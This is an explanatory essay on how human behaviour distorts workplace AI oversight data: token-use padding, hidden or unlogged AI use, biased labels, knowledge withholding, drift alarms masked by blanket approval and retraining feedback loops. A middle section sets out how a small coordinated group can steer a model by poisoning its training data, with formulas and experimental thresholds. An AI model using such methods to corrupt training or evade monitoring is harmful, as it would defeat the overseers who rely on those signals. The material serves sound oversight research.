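A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude, to track token use across the company's more than 85,000 workers. It listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times as much, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million at list prices.

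Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Engineers there told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. They said this was obvious from the stored prompts, which colleagues could open. Meta's own records therefore contained evidence of padding that a token count didn't reveal.

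One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model. This is a guess, but if it is right, some of that data consists of requests for software that nobody wanted.

Gergely also heard from an engineer at Microsoft who was padding their AI use to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes that the engineer immediately threw away. The engineer also gave agents tasks that would have been much faster to do by hand, then watched them fail. These failures distort the record of the AI's performance as well as the amount of use, because an overseer who counted failed tasks would blame the AI for failing at work that the engineer would not normally have given it.

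At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers their AI spending and the minimum the company expected, which was recently $170 a month across two coding tools. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if nobody finds a new use for the tools.

These accounts from a small number of employees are good evidence that padding happened at four companies, but they can't show how much of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was padding. Some heavy use was presumably worthwhile. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

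### Goodhart's law and the companies' response

Tokenmaxxing is a simple case of Goodhart's law. Before anyone rewarded token use, an engineer who used twice as many tokens as a colleague had probably found more work for the AI to do, because neither had a reason to waste them. Once using more tokens earns a higher ranking or a reward from a manager, an engineer can double the count by leaving an agent running overnight. The logged count is still accurate, but it has become a worse guide to useful work.

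*'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down the KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May 2026. Amazon announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate, though an engineer could still split one change into several small ones.

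Amazon kept counting AI use. In a memo published in October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token use and similar metrics "deeply flawed" but said they correlated well with results that matter. Amazon uses them partly because long-term results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. The correlation may well be real, since teams that do a lot of useful work with AI also use a lot of tokens. But it could be strong even if many individual uses were padding, so an overseer can't use it to work out how many uses were genuine, which they need to know to calculate an incident rate.

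The memo also told engineers that if AI doesn't help their work, this is "a finding, not a failing", and asked them to document why. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo advised managers to look at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, to learn why some people use it so little and whether the heaviest users deliver more. This could catch extreme padding, but it would miss someone who pads just enough to reach the middle, as the Salesforce engineers did.

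Shopify, which built an early token leaderboard in 2025, renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the highest spenders what they are doing, and the company cuts off an account when spending jumps within a day. Gergely thinks these checks would have exposed most tokenmaxxing, but they too focus on the highest spending.

Claudeonomics disappeared two days after The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee who built it had decided to take it down. By then its total had reached 73.7 trillion tokens, according to 卜's *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！* (roughly, "After Amazon, Meta limits AI use too"). Bosworth had publicly said of his best engineer's spending, "Keep doing it. No limit," but in April he wrote to staff that nobody should use AI for its own sake.

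In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would cap their token use. It was also building a central dashboard with alerts for unusual spending and planned formal token budgets for 2027. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uber and AT&T were capping AI use too. By October, Meta and Microsoft were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*.

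Caps save money but make the logs harder to compare over time. If logged use falls by a third after a cap, workers may have stopped padding their use, given up some useful work or moved to tools the company can't see. In any of these cases, an overseer could be wrong to conclude that interest in AI has declined.

### Pretending to use AI

Some workers get credit for using AI without using it. In the Software Finder survey that Lichtenberg reported, 13% of American workers admitted to pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. Only 6% believed their managers accurately understood how often employees used the tools.

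The effect on the log depends on how people pretend. If a handler opens the assistant, leaves it on screen and writes the letter herself, the log records a use that never happened. If she only tells her manager that AI helped, the log stays accurate but the manager is misled. Either way, the AI may get the credit or blame for a letter she wrote herself. The 6% figure measures workers' opinions of their managers, and those opinions may be unfair, but workers who think their managers can't tell have little reason to stop pretending.

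WalkMe's annual survey suggests that a related kind of pretence is becoming less common. The share of workers who admitted that they had pretended in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026, according to *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share who had passed off AI-generated work as their own also fell, from 48.7% to 32.5%. The 2026 survey covered 2,037 working American adults.

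WalkMe sells adoption software, so it benefits when employers worry about how their workers use AI. It attributes the fall to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. The figures also don't show how much AI use went unlogged. A worker who presents a report written with the company's assistant as her own work deceives her boss, but the company still has a record of the use.

### Relying less on AI when someone is watching

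Workers who hide their AI use may have good reason to expect disapproval. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of peers who relied on generative AI. Another, by Ling and colleagues, found that people under-report their AI use even in a university survey, where little is at stake.

Almog tested whether such worries change how people work. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and chair. Workers chose a category for each image and then saw the AI's choice. If the two differed, they could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

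The job paid $10, and workers knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on an HR specialist's scores. Almog randomly assigned a third of the workers to a group in which the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

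| | AI reliance hidden from the evaluator | AI reliance visible to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched answers 14% less often and made more mistakes. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing when to trust the AI. Almog randomly reversed 14% of the unobserved workers' switches in the data. This cut their average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the observed workers' 20.3. If the observed workers had just become pickier, they would have given up the switches they were least sure about, and their accuracy should have fallen less than it would from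 random reversals.

Almog explains the result with a rule that a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If she expects each switch to hurt her as much as losing a tenth of a correct answer, her threshold falls to 75%, and she will reject some advice that would have helped. If she expects a reward for using AI, her threshold rises above 85%, and she will accept some advice she should have rejected. In this model, pressure in either direction makes her less accurate, so a company that rewards AI use can cause errors too.

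Workers may be right to fear a penalty for relying on AI. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another's records and paid them for favouring people who would be accurate. They still marked down reliance on AI, and counted three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Workers behaved no differently when told that the HR specialist had been reassured about their good track record. When Almog let workers choose one quality to be praised in their public feedback, 11.9% of the unobserved group chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also reveal whether they used AI more than average.

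This is strong evidence that being observed can change how people use AI, because the groups differed only in what the evaluator would see. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in an ordinary job, since the work lasted about half an hour, the employer was a stranger, and no worker was more accurate alone than the AI. With a poor tool, the same reluctance could prevent mistakes. Almog expects the effect to be larger in most workplaces, where people are less sure what their evaluators want.

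In the experiment, observed workers rejected the AI's answer in 44% of disagreements and unobserved workers in 36%. Both groups used the same AI and every click was recorded correctly, but a manager who counted rejections as errors would conclude that the AI was worse in the observed group.

### Use that never reaches the log

Almog's workers could rely on the AI less, but unlike many employees, they couldn't use it in secret. Gartner found that 88% of employees with access to company AI also used personal tools for business, which suggests that employers may have no log of a lot of work.

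Suppose one of the insurer's handlers pastes a customer's medical report into a chatbot on her phone because it writes better summaries than the company's assistant. The chatbot leaves out an injury, she copies the summary into the file, and the insurer pays too little. If the customer complains, an investigator will find a bad summary under the handler's name and probably record a human error. The handler could correct the record only by admitting that she broke the rules and shared private medical details.

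The insurer then has no record of either the AI use or the incident, so it can't check the prompt to find out what went wrong or warn other handlers who use the same chatbot. If workers turn to personal tools for their hardest cases, the unlogged uses may be riskier than the logged ones. The insurer's own assistant could then have a clean record while the claims department has a serious AI problem.

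### Incident rates with the wrong denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of uses. Suppose the insurer's assistant has 10 incidents in 10,000 logged uses, a rate of 0.1%. If half of those uses are padding and the padding causes no incidents, all 10 incidents came from 5,000 genuine uses, and the true rate is 0.2%. As long as padding causes no incidents, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by the genuine share of uses, so if only a tenth of logged uses were genuine, the true rate would be ten times the recorded one.

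Padding may also cause some incidents. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that what looked like careless AI-written code had contributed to outages, and that one engineer seemed to care more about how much code they produced than how good it was. If 3 of the insurer's 10 incidents came from padding, the rate in genuine use would be 7 in 5,000, or 0.14%.

Now add 5,000 uses of personal chatbots, with 20 incidents that nobody has traced to AI.

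| Type of use | Uses | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, logged | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Padding, logged | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Genuine, unlogged | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| **What the insurer sees** | **10,000** | **10** | **0.1%** |
| **All genuine use** | **10,000** | **30** | **0.3%** |

The insurer's estimate of exposure is right only because the padding exactly offsets the missing uses. The incident rate it calculates is still only a third of the true rate. Checking the total against another source, such as a staff survey about how often people use AI, could therefore falsely reassure the insurer.

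Changes in padding can also look like changes in safety. If half of the logged uses become padding in March, the recorded incident rate will fall by half, and managers may credit a new training course. If the insurer scraps its leaderboard in June and the padding stops, the rate will double, and managers may blame the latest software update. Padding also distorts comparisons between departments, since the department that pads most will tend to look safest.

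Even a record with no incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible incident rate for such a record at three divided by the number of uses, or 0.03% for 10,000 uses. If half of those uses were made just to inflate the count, the insurer can rule out only rates above 0.06%. Its record also doesn't cover the chatbots on its workers' phones.

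Auditors who follow the log will also look in the wrong places. Suppose the claims team logged 8,000 of the insurer's 10,000 uses, including all 5,000 padded ones, and the complaints team logged the other 2,000. An auditor who has time to read 200 sessions and divides them in proportion to logged use will read 160 from claims and 40 from complaints. About 100 of the claims sessions will be padding. The complaints team does 40% of the genuine logged work but makes up only 20% of the audit, and the auditor will read no sessions from the personal chatbots, which cause two thirds of the incidents.

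## Bad labels and withheld knowledge

Padded usage logs mislead the people who read them but leave the AI unchanged. Labels, ratings and corrections can change the AI as well, because developers train later versions on them.

Suppose the triage tool sends a burst-pipe claim to quick payment, and a senior handler later labels it as a case for a specialist. The provider's engineers can use her label to train the model or to evaluate it. In training, they adjust the model so its outputs match labels like hers more often. In evaluation, they report how often the model matches the labels on claims it hasn't seen before. A wrong label in training can make the tool worse, but in evaluation it only makes the tool look better or worse than it is. If the same handlers supply both sets of labels and make the same mistake throughout, the model can learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it.

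Workers also supply training data while doing other work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that an employer can log a worker's corrections to AI output and use them as feedback data to improve a shared tool. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) describe customer-service models that companies train on call transcripts, many of them marked to show which came from top performers. Other software records an employee clicking through forms and then copies the routine.

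Bad data can enter at any of these points. A careless handler approves a draft letter without reading it, and the letter becomes an example of good work. A hostile handler enters a label she knows is wrong. A handler protecting her job may choose the right route but leave out the reason, for instance that the plumber's invoice is older than the leak. An engineer who checks labels for accuracy could catch the wrong ones, but the third handler's label is correct, so the engineer has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

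### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose the insurer asks its staff to compare letters drafted by AI with letters written by colleagues, and the raters can tell which is which. If everyone judged honestly, the AI would win 54% of the comparisons. Now suppose 10% of the raters choose at random because they are tired or in a hurry. The AI wins half of their comparisons and 54% of the rest, for a total of 53.6%. If those raters instead always choose the colleague's letter, the AI wins none of their comparisons and its total falls to 48.6%.

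More ratings help only in the first case, where the bad raters answer at random. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the insurer can be confident that an AI scoring 53.6% is better than its staff. The random raters have slightly reduced the precision of the result, but the insurer could recover it by collecting about 23% more ratings. With hostile raters, the same 10,000 comparisons would make the insurer confident that the AI is worse, and a million would make it even more confident.

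| What the insurer measures | All raters honest | 10% answer at random | 10% always mark the AI down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons the AI wins | 54% | 53.6% | 48.6% |
| Share of AI letters rated acceptable | 90% | 86% | 81% |

Random answers can also bias a result, as the second row shows. They pull any yes-or-no score towards 50%, however many ratings are collected. The insurer can correct for this if it knows how many raters are guessing, which it could estimate from seeded cases (letters with a known right answer).

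The insurer could also have several people rate each letter and go with the majority. If honest raters are always right, a single rating of an acceptable letter is wrong 5% of the time with the random raters and 10% of the time with the hostile ones. With three raters per letter, the majority is wrong 0.7% and 2.8% of the time. Honest raters can therefore outvote a hostile minority whose members are spread thinly. Voting fails if the hostile raters all work in the office that handles flood claims, and the insurer normally has only one handler see each claim, which rules voting out.

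### When paid workers get their labels from AI

Developers also buy labels and written examples from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms. These workers usually have no job that the AI threatens, but they earn more per hour if they work faster.

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector on summaries known to come from people or from ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new ones. It classed 21 of them (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) under a stricter threshold. Keystroke records supported the result. The detector classed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human, and most of those it classed as AI-written shared little text with the original abstract. The records also showed that some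 workers had used a more traditional shortcut, pasting in phrases or whole abstracts and rearranging them.

This is good evidence that the problem existed within months of ChatGPT's release, but the sample was only 44 people doing one task well suited to a chatbot. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of 20% to 61% across the two thresholds. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, since workers' habits and the models have changed. The detector was also trained to recognise the ChatGPT of 2023, so it might miss text from a current model.

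AI-written labels can do more damage than random ones because their errors tend to coincide with those of the AI being checked. Suppose the triage tool is wrong on 5% of claims, and the labellers secretly get 40% of their labels from a chatbot that makes half of the same mistakes and no others. On those claims, the tool will seem wrong only 2.5% of the time, so its overall measured error rate will be 4%. The labels are biased in the tool's favour even though nobody planned it, and hiring more labellers who use the same chatbot won't correct this.

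### Withholding knowledge from AI

An employee whose knowledge could help to replace her has a motive to withhold it that most crowd workers lack. To test how workers respond when they learn of this possibility, Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that companies can train AI systems on data they collect by monitoring their staff.

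Workers who saw that explanation said they were more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to withhold documentation of their work. Among workers with useful information in private messages or personal AI prompts, those who saw the explanation were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. Workers who saw it were also less willing to let a developer use their survey answers to train an AI that fills in surveys. This choice was closer to a real one because many of them earned money from surveys.

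In the experiment, learning about AI training changed what people said they would do, though the effects were mostly modest. Cullen and colleagues did not observe anyone withholding knowledge at work. Their claim that withholding is rational comes from a separate mathematical model. In it, a company uses what workers reveal in the first period to build an AI that can partly replace them in the second, which weakens their position when they negotiate pay. Workers who foresee this reveal less, so output falls immediately and the AI is worse than it could have been. Under some conditions, even the company ends up worse off than if it had promised not to train on its workers' data.

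The model assumes that employers can't see what each worker knows, and this also makes it hard for an overseer to detect withholding. If the insurer's best fraud investigators keep their methods to themselves, the next version of the triage tool will be poor at spotting fraud. Managers could easily conclude that detecting fraud is too difficult for AI.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing a decision. They gave each of 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount or handling a complaint about a manager.

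Software then extracted reusable lessons from the participants' answers, written reasoning and chats with simulated colleagues. Song and colleagues asked a random half of the participants whether AI systems could reuse this material, and the other half whether human professionals could.

Of those asked about AI, 23 out of 30 (77%) agreed, compared with 30 out of 31 (97%) of those asked about people. The pattern was broadly the same when participants decided whether to add their material to a real repository. This evidence is suggestive but fragile, because the difference would have fallen just short of statistical significance if one more person had agreed to AI reuse. Most people also agreed to AI reuse, and those who refused did so openly. An employer can see an open refusal in its records, unlike a deliberately thin answer.

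Some researchers make much stronger claims. *Understanding knowledge hiding under technological turbulence caused by artificial intelligence and robotics* concludes that knowledge hiding is above all a strategy to sabotage automation. But it infers this motive from a statistical model of how factors relate to each other, and did not observe any sabotage. Research in this field also tends to measure whether workers hide knowledge from other people, rather than from AI. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior*, for example, defines knowledge hiding as concealing what one knows or evading the question when other people ask. A worker who refuses to help a rival colleague may still correct an AI's drafts carefully.

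Withholding knowledge from an AI assistant can also harm the worker. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* notes that it may mean giving up the tools used to organise the work. A handler who never corrects the assistant keeps her expertise to herself, but she also has to put up with its mistakes.

### Colleagues turned into software

In China, this conflict became public in the spring of 2026. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, released an AI agent called colleague.skill, which uses a team's data from workplace apps to write weekly reports and review code. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that he wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory, and that programmers gave the project nearly 15,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days.

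Others saw a way to "distil" employees into digital stand-ins that would keep working after they left. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, felt "a sharp, visceral discomfort" and built an "anti-distillation" tool within days. A summary published with a later cover story by Caixin (2026) says the tool replaces the key insights in a work document with accurate but useless text, while the worker keeps the original. The summary mentions over 4 million views, which reflect wide interest but don't measure how many workers gave their employer an altered document.

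Meta's dispute with its staff was about recordings of their computer use. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which logged American employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and took occasional screenshots. A spokesperson told LeadDev that models needed real examples of how people use computers (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). Meta also said it would not use the data in performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. That promise did not address workers' fear of being replaced. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" in an internal memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

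Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). They worried about passwords and immigration documents as well as their jobs. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. It suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer found that people across the company could open the data. Meta says taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

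Even workers who used a pause button or an opt-out honestly would leave uneven gaps in the recordings. A model trained on what remained would have few examples of sensitive work, and if the programme were optional, all of its examples would come from volunteers.

The reporting on Meta describes open protest and does not identify anyone who falsified data. Meta has not said whether it trained a model on those recordings, so their effect on its AI is unknown. Most other evidence that employees deliberately corrupt AI data is also indirect. Workers have admitted to it in surveys such as Writer's, but nobody matched those admissions to particular records. The evidence that employees withhold knowledge from AI consists mostly of stated intentions, simulated choices and statistical inference. Deliberate corruption probably happens, but no one has measured how much corrupted data reaches a model.

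### How small a group can steer a model

There is better theoretical work on how much a group could achieve if it tried. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied people who agree to change their own data to influence a company's model. The researchers had gig workers in mind and treated this as a legitimate way for workers to pursue their interests.

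The size of the group is written α, the share of the people in the training data who take part. If 500 out of 100,000 records come from the group, α is 0.5%. In the simplest case, its members add a distinctive signal to their records and attach the label they want the model to learn. They succeed to the extent that the model later gives that label to any record with the signal. For a model that learns perfectly from its data, the success rate S is at least:

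S ≥ 1 − Δ · ξ · (1 − α) / α

Here ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal, and Δ (delta) measures how strongly those records point to a different label, from 0 to 1. The formula compares the number of ordinary records containing the signal, weighted by Δ, with the number of records the group controls. Suppose the signal appears in 0.01% of ordinary records, and they all point to a different label, so Δ is 1. There are then about 10 such records against the group's 500, and S is at least 98%. If the signal appears in 1% of ordinary records, there are about 995 such records, and the formula guarantees nothing. The full version also allows for a model that learns imperfectly. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the formula in 2024.

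A group's share of all the data can therefore matter less than its share of the relevant data. Ten per cent of the insurer's handlers would have little influence over common claims if their colleagues labelled the same kinds of claim honestly. But three handlers who deal with nearly all the claims for antique boats could largely determine what the tool learns about them, whether the three were acting together or had picked up the same bad habit.

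Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform, using a language model that tags each résumé with up to ten computing skills. No freelancers took part, because the researchers altered a random share of the training data themselves in more than 2,000 training runs. When they changed both text and labels, they could reliably control the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, which was 1% to 5% of the dataset depending on the skill. Even then, the model added the skill to its tags but did not consistently rank it first.

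When the researchers randomised a small fraction of the labels, the group's text-only method became much better at controlling the model's first choice, because the random errors weakened the evidence that the group had to overcome. An employer that tolerates careless labels, expecting the errors to average out, may make its model easier for a coordinated minority to steer. Training the model for longer also helped the group.

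*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group with nearly 100% success on its own could drop to about 25% when a second group was trying to influence the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) worked out bounds for several groups at once and confirmed them on classifiers trained on edited synthetic and US Census data. Real workforces may well contain rival groups, such as one that wants the triage tool to fail and another that wants it to send more claims to specialists. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) reports that there is little research on collective action by employees inside AI laboratories.

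All of these tests assume the group already exists, but forming one may be the hardest part. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model of participation, a member gains S but loses c by taking part, while someone who stays out still gets a share γ (gamma) of the benefit. Joining makes sense only if S is greater than c / (1 − γ). If sabotage saved the claims department from automation, handlers who had done nothing would keep their jobs too, so γ would be close to 1. With γ at 0.9 and even a modest c of 0.2, S would have to exceed 2, but it can't be more than 1. A purely self-interested handler would therefore let her colleagues take the risk of being fired. Handlers could still join out of anger or loyalty, as workers do in strikes, but a secret group has to recruit without management finding out.

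## What retraining and alarms do with distorted data

The insurer also uses its handlers' clicks in two ways that don't require anyone to look at individual claims. Monitoring software warns the quality team if the override rate climbs, and the provider retrains the triage tool on what handlers accepted and rejected. Misleading clicks can therefore suppress a warning now and change the tool's recommendations after it is retrained.

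### When a worse tool sets off no alarm

Overseers watch for drift, a change over time in how well an AI system performs. The correct answers needed to check the system are usually too scarce or arrive too late to reveal drift quickly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring them after release. Overseers who do monitor a system often have to rely on staff for signs of trouble. Gaube and colleagues list clusters of overrides, IT tickets, and incident and near-miss reports among the signals to watch. These signals depend on people bothering to object, so they can all weaken at once if staff approve everything.

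Suppose the triage tool's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, while handlers who check its work still override 80% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones. If every handler keeps checking, the override rate rises from 5.9% to 9.8% and the alarm goes off. But if blanket approval spreads from none of the handlers to 40% over the same period, only the other 60% produce overrides. The overall rate is then 60% of 9.8%, which is still 5.9%, so the alarm doesn't go off.

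| Per 10,000 claims | Before | Tool gets worse, everyone checks | Tool gets worse, 40% approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 590 | 980 | 588 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 800 | 480 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 200 | 520 |
| Overrides that mark real errors | 68% | 82% | 82% |

Handlers now miss more than five times as many errors as before, but the number of overrides has fallen by only two. Reviewing a sample of the overrides would reassure the quality team even more, because more of them would be correct.

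One event could cause both changes. After a winter of severe storms, for example, the tool would see kinds of damage it had rarely met in training, and handlers with a backlog would have less time to check its advice. If the tool had stayed the same while blanket approval spread, the override rate would have dropped to 3.5%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that falling disagreement can be a sign of growing acquiescence, but a manager might welcome the drop as an improvement.

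A more complex alarm has the same weakness if it uses the same data. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts, which add up small departures from normal until the total passes a limit. Suppose the insurer adds each month's overrides above 640 to a running total, subtracts any shortfall without letting the total fall below zero, and sounds an alarm at 200. If everyone checked, the worse tool would produce 980 overrides a month and set off the alarm in the first month. With 588 overrides a month, the total would stay at zero however long the problem lasted.

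The chart is more likely to detect gradual changes. If the error rate rises by half a point a month for ten months, and another 4% of the staff stop checking each month, overrides climb to 628 in the fifth month, then fall back to 588. A chart that started below 640 could detect this rise, but only if overrides normally varied very little from month to month.

The clinical proposal relies on better data than the insurer's chart. It would randomly audit cases and track how often clinicians disagree with an AI "judge" that scores another system's work. The paper also mentions a related test that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths linked to Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of his patients. Deaths are recorded whatever staff think of the monitoring system, whereas an override exists only if a handler chooses to make one.

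Drift can also go unnoticed when everyone works carefully. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that a model's errors can shift towards the cases that clinicians also get wrong, even while the model improves on average. If the triage tool made 500 new errors that no handler could recognise, the insurer would see 580 overrides, ten fewer than before.

### Retraining on what workers accept

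In the bad month, handlers leave 9,412 recommendations unchallenged. If the provider treats all of these as correct, 520 wrong recommendations enter the training data as examples to follow, compared with 100 before. The training data also includes 108 right recommendations marked as mistakes. The provider would estimate the tool's accuracy at 94.1% in both months, although its actual accuracy fell from 95% to 90%.

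*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which decisions based on a model's earlier predictions affect the data that developers use to train or test it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. If a programmer is on the phone, or refuses on principle to read suggestions, good suggestions therefore enter the training data as rejected ones.

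Retraining doesn't have to make these errors worse. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied systems whose predictions influence the data used to train the next version. In the simplest case, the next version is

f(next) = (α · f* + β · f(now)) / (1 + δ)

Here f(now) is the current model's prediction, and f* is the "stable signal", the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model. α and β measure how strongly each affects the new data. Developers choose the penalty δ, which discourages large predictions and can be zero.

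If 40% of handlers copy the tool's output and the other 60% always record the right answer, α is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With no penalty, each retraining removes 60% of the gap between the tool and the right answers, leaving 6.4% of the original gap after three rounds. If 95% of handlers copied the tool, 60% of the gap would remain after ten rounds. If all of them did, α would be zero and the tool would never improve. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty lets retraining recover the pattern of the stable signal even when the model's influence is much stronger, although the predictions may be too large or too small.

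This is a good reason to doubt that blanket approval must ruin a tool, as long as some people keep checking. But a stable signal can still be wrong. If the careful handlers send every flood claim to a specialist out of habit, whatever the tool recommends, their habit is part of the stable signal and retraining will reproduce it. Retraining will also reproduce a protest that doesn't depend on the tool's output. The theory also assumes unlimited data, in which every kind of case keeps appearing with an outcome attached.

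Real systems often break that last assumption. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, studied algorithms that learn only from people's responses to the items the algorithms select. Those responses can reveal that a selected item was irrelevant, but not that a relevant item was left out. Similarly, a specialist's investigation can show that a claim the triage tool flagged as suspicious was honest. But if handlers approve quick payments without looking, the tool gets no data showing that a claim it passed was fraudulent.

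### Users who know that the system is learning

So far, handlers' responses have depended on how carefully they check and what they think of the claim. They may also consider what the system will do next. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game between one user and a platform. In each round, the platform makes a proposition, such as offering a driver a ride, and the user responds with a behaviour, such as accepting or declining it. Both then receive a payoff.

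The platform starts with a set of possible user models and a probability that each describes the user. After each response, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by the probability that such a user would have responded that way, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a ride platform assigns equal probability to two models of a driver, one who accepts 90% of airport trips and one who accepts 30%. If the driver declines an airport trip, the probability of the first model falls from 50% to 12.5%.

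A naive user does whatever benefits her most now, while a strategic user works out how the platform will eventually model her and chooses the behaviour with the greatest long-run benefit, minus the effort of acting against her immediate preferences. For example, a driver might decline an airport trip she would enjoy so that the platform stops offering her airport trips.

Cen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a site that recommends horror films and comedies. Suppose it has 100 of each and classifies each viewer as a horror fan, a comedy fan or someone who watches anything. It mostly recommends what it predicts the viewer will click on, with an occasional random choice. One viewer likes 75 of the horror films and 50 of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the site classifies her as someone who watches anything, shows her both genres equally and gets a click on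 62.5% of its recommendations. If she ignores the comedies, the site classifies her as a horror fan, shows her almost nothing else and gets a click on about 75%. Her pretence helps both her and the site. More generally, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff when the user and the platform want exactly the same thing, as long as the platform doesn't change its methods.

The site misjudges a different algorithm when it uses her clicks to evaluate it. Suppose the algorithm adds a filter that hides most toxic films, and the toxic films are the 75 horror films she likes and the 50 comedies she dislikes. Her click data suggest that she clicks on three quarters of horror films and no comedies, so the site predicts no gain from the filter. But with the filter in place, she would start posing as a comedy fan, see almost nothing but comedies she likes, and click on nearly all of them.

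Adding more user models can also backfire. Another viewer likes 50 horror films and one comedy. She ignores the comedy to pass as a horror fan, and clicks on half of the films she sees. The site then adds a model of someone who clicks on about half the films of any kind. If the horror fan in its original model clicks on nearly every horror film, the new model fits her record better, so the site starts showing her both genres equally. To pass as a horror fan again, she would have to click on many films she dislikes, which isn't worth it to her. The site now gets a click on about 26% of its recommendations, down from 50%.

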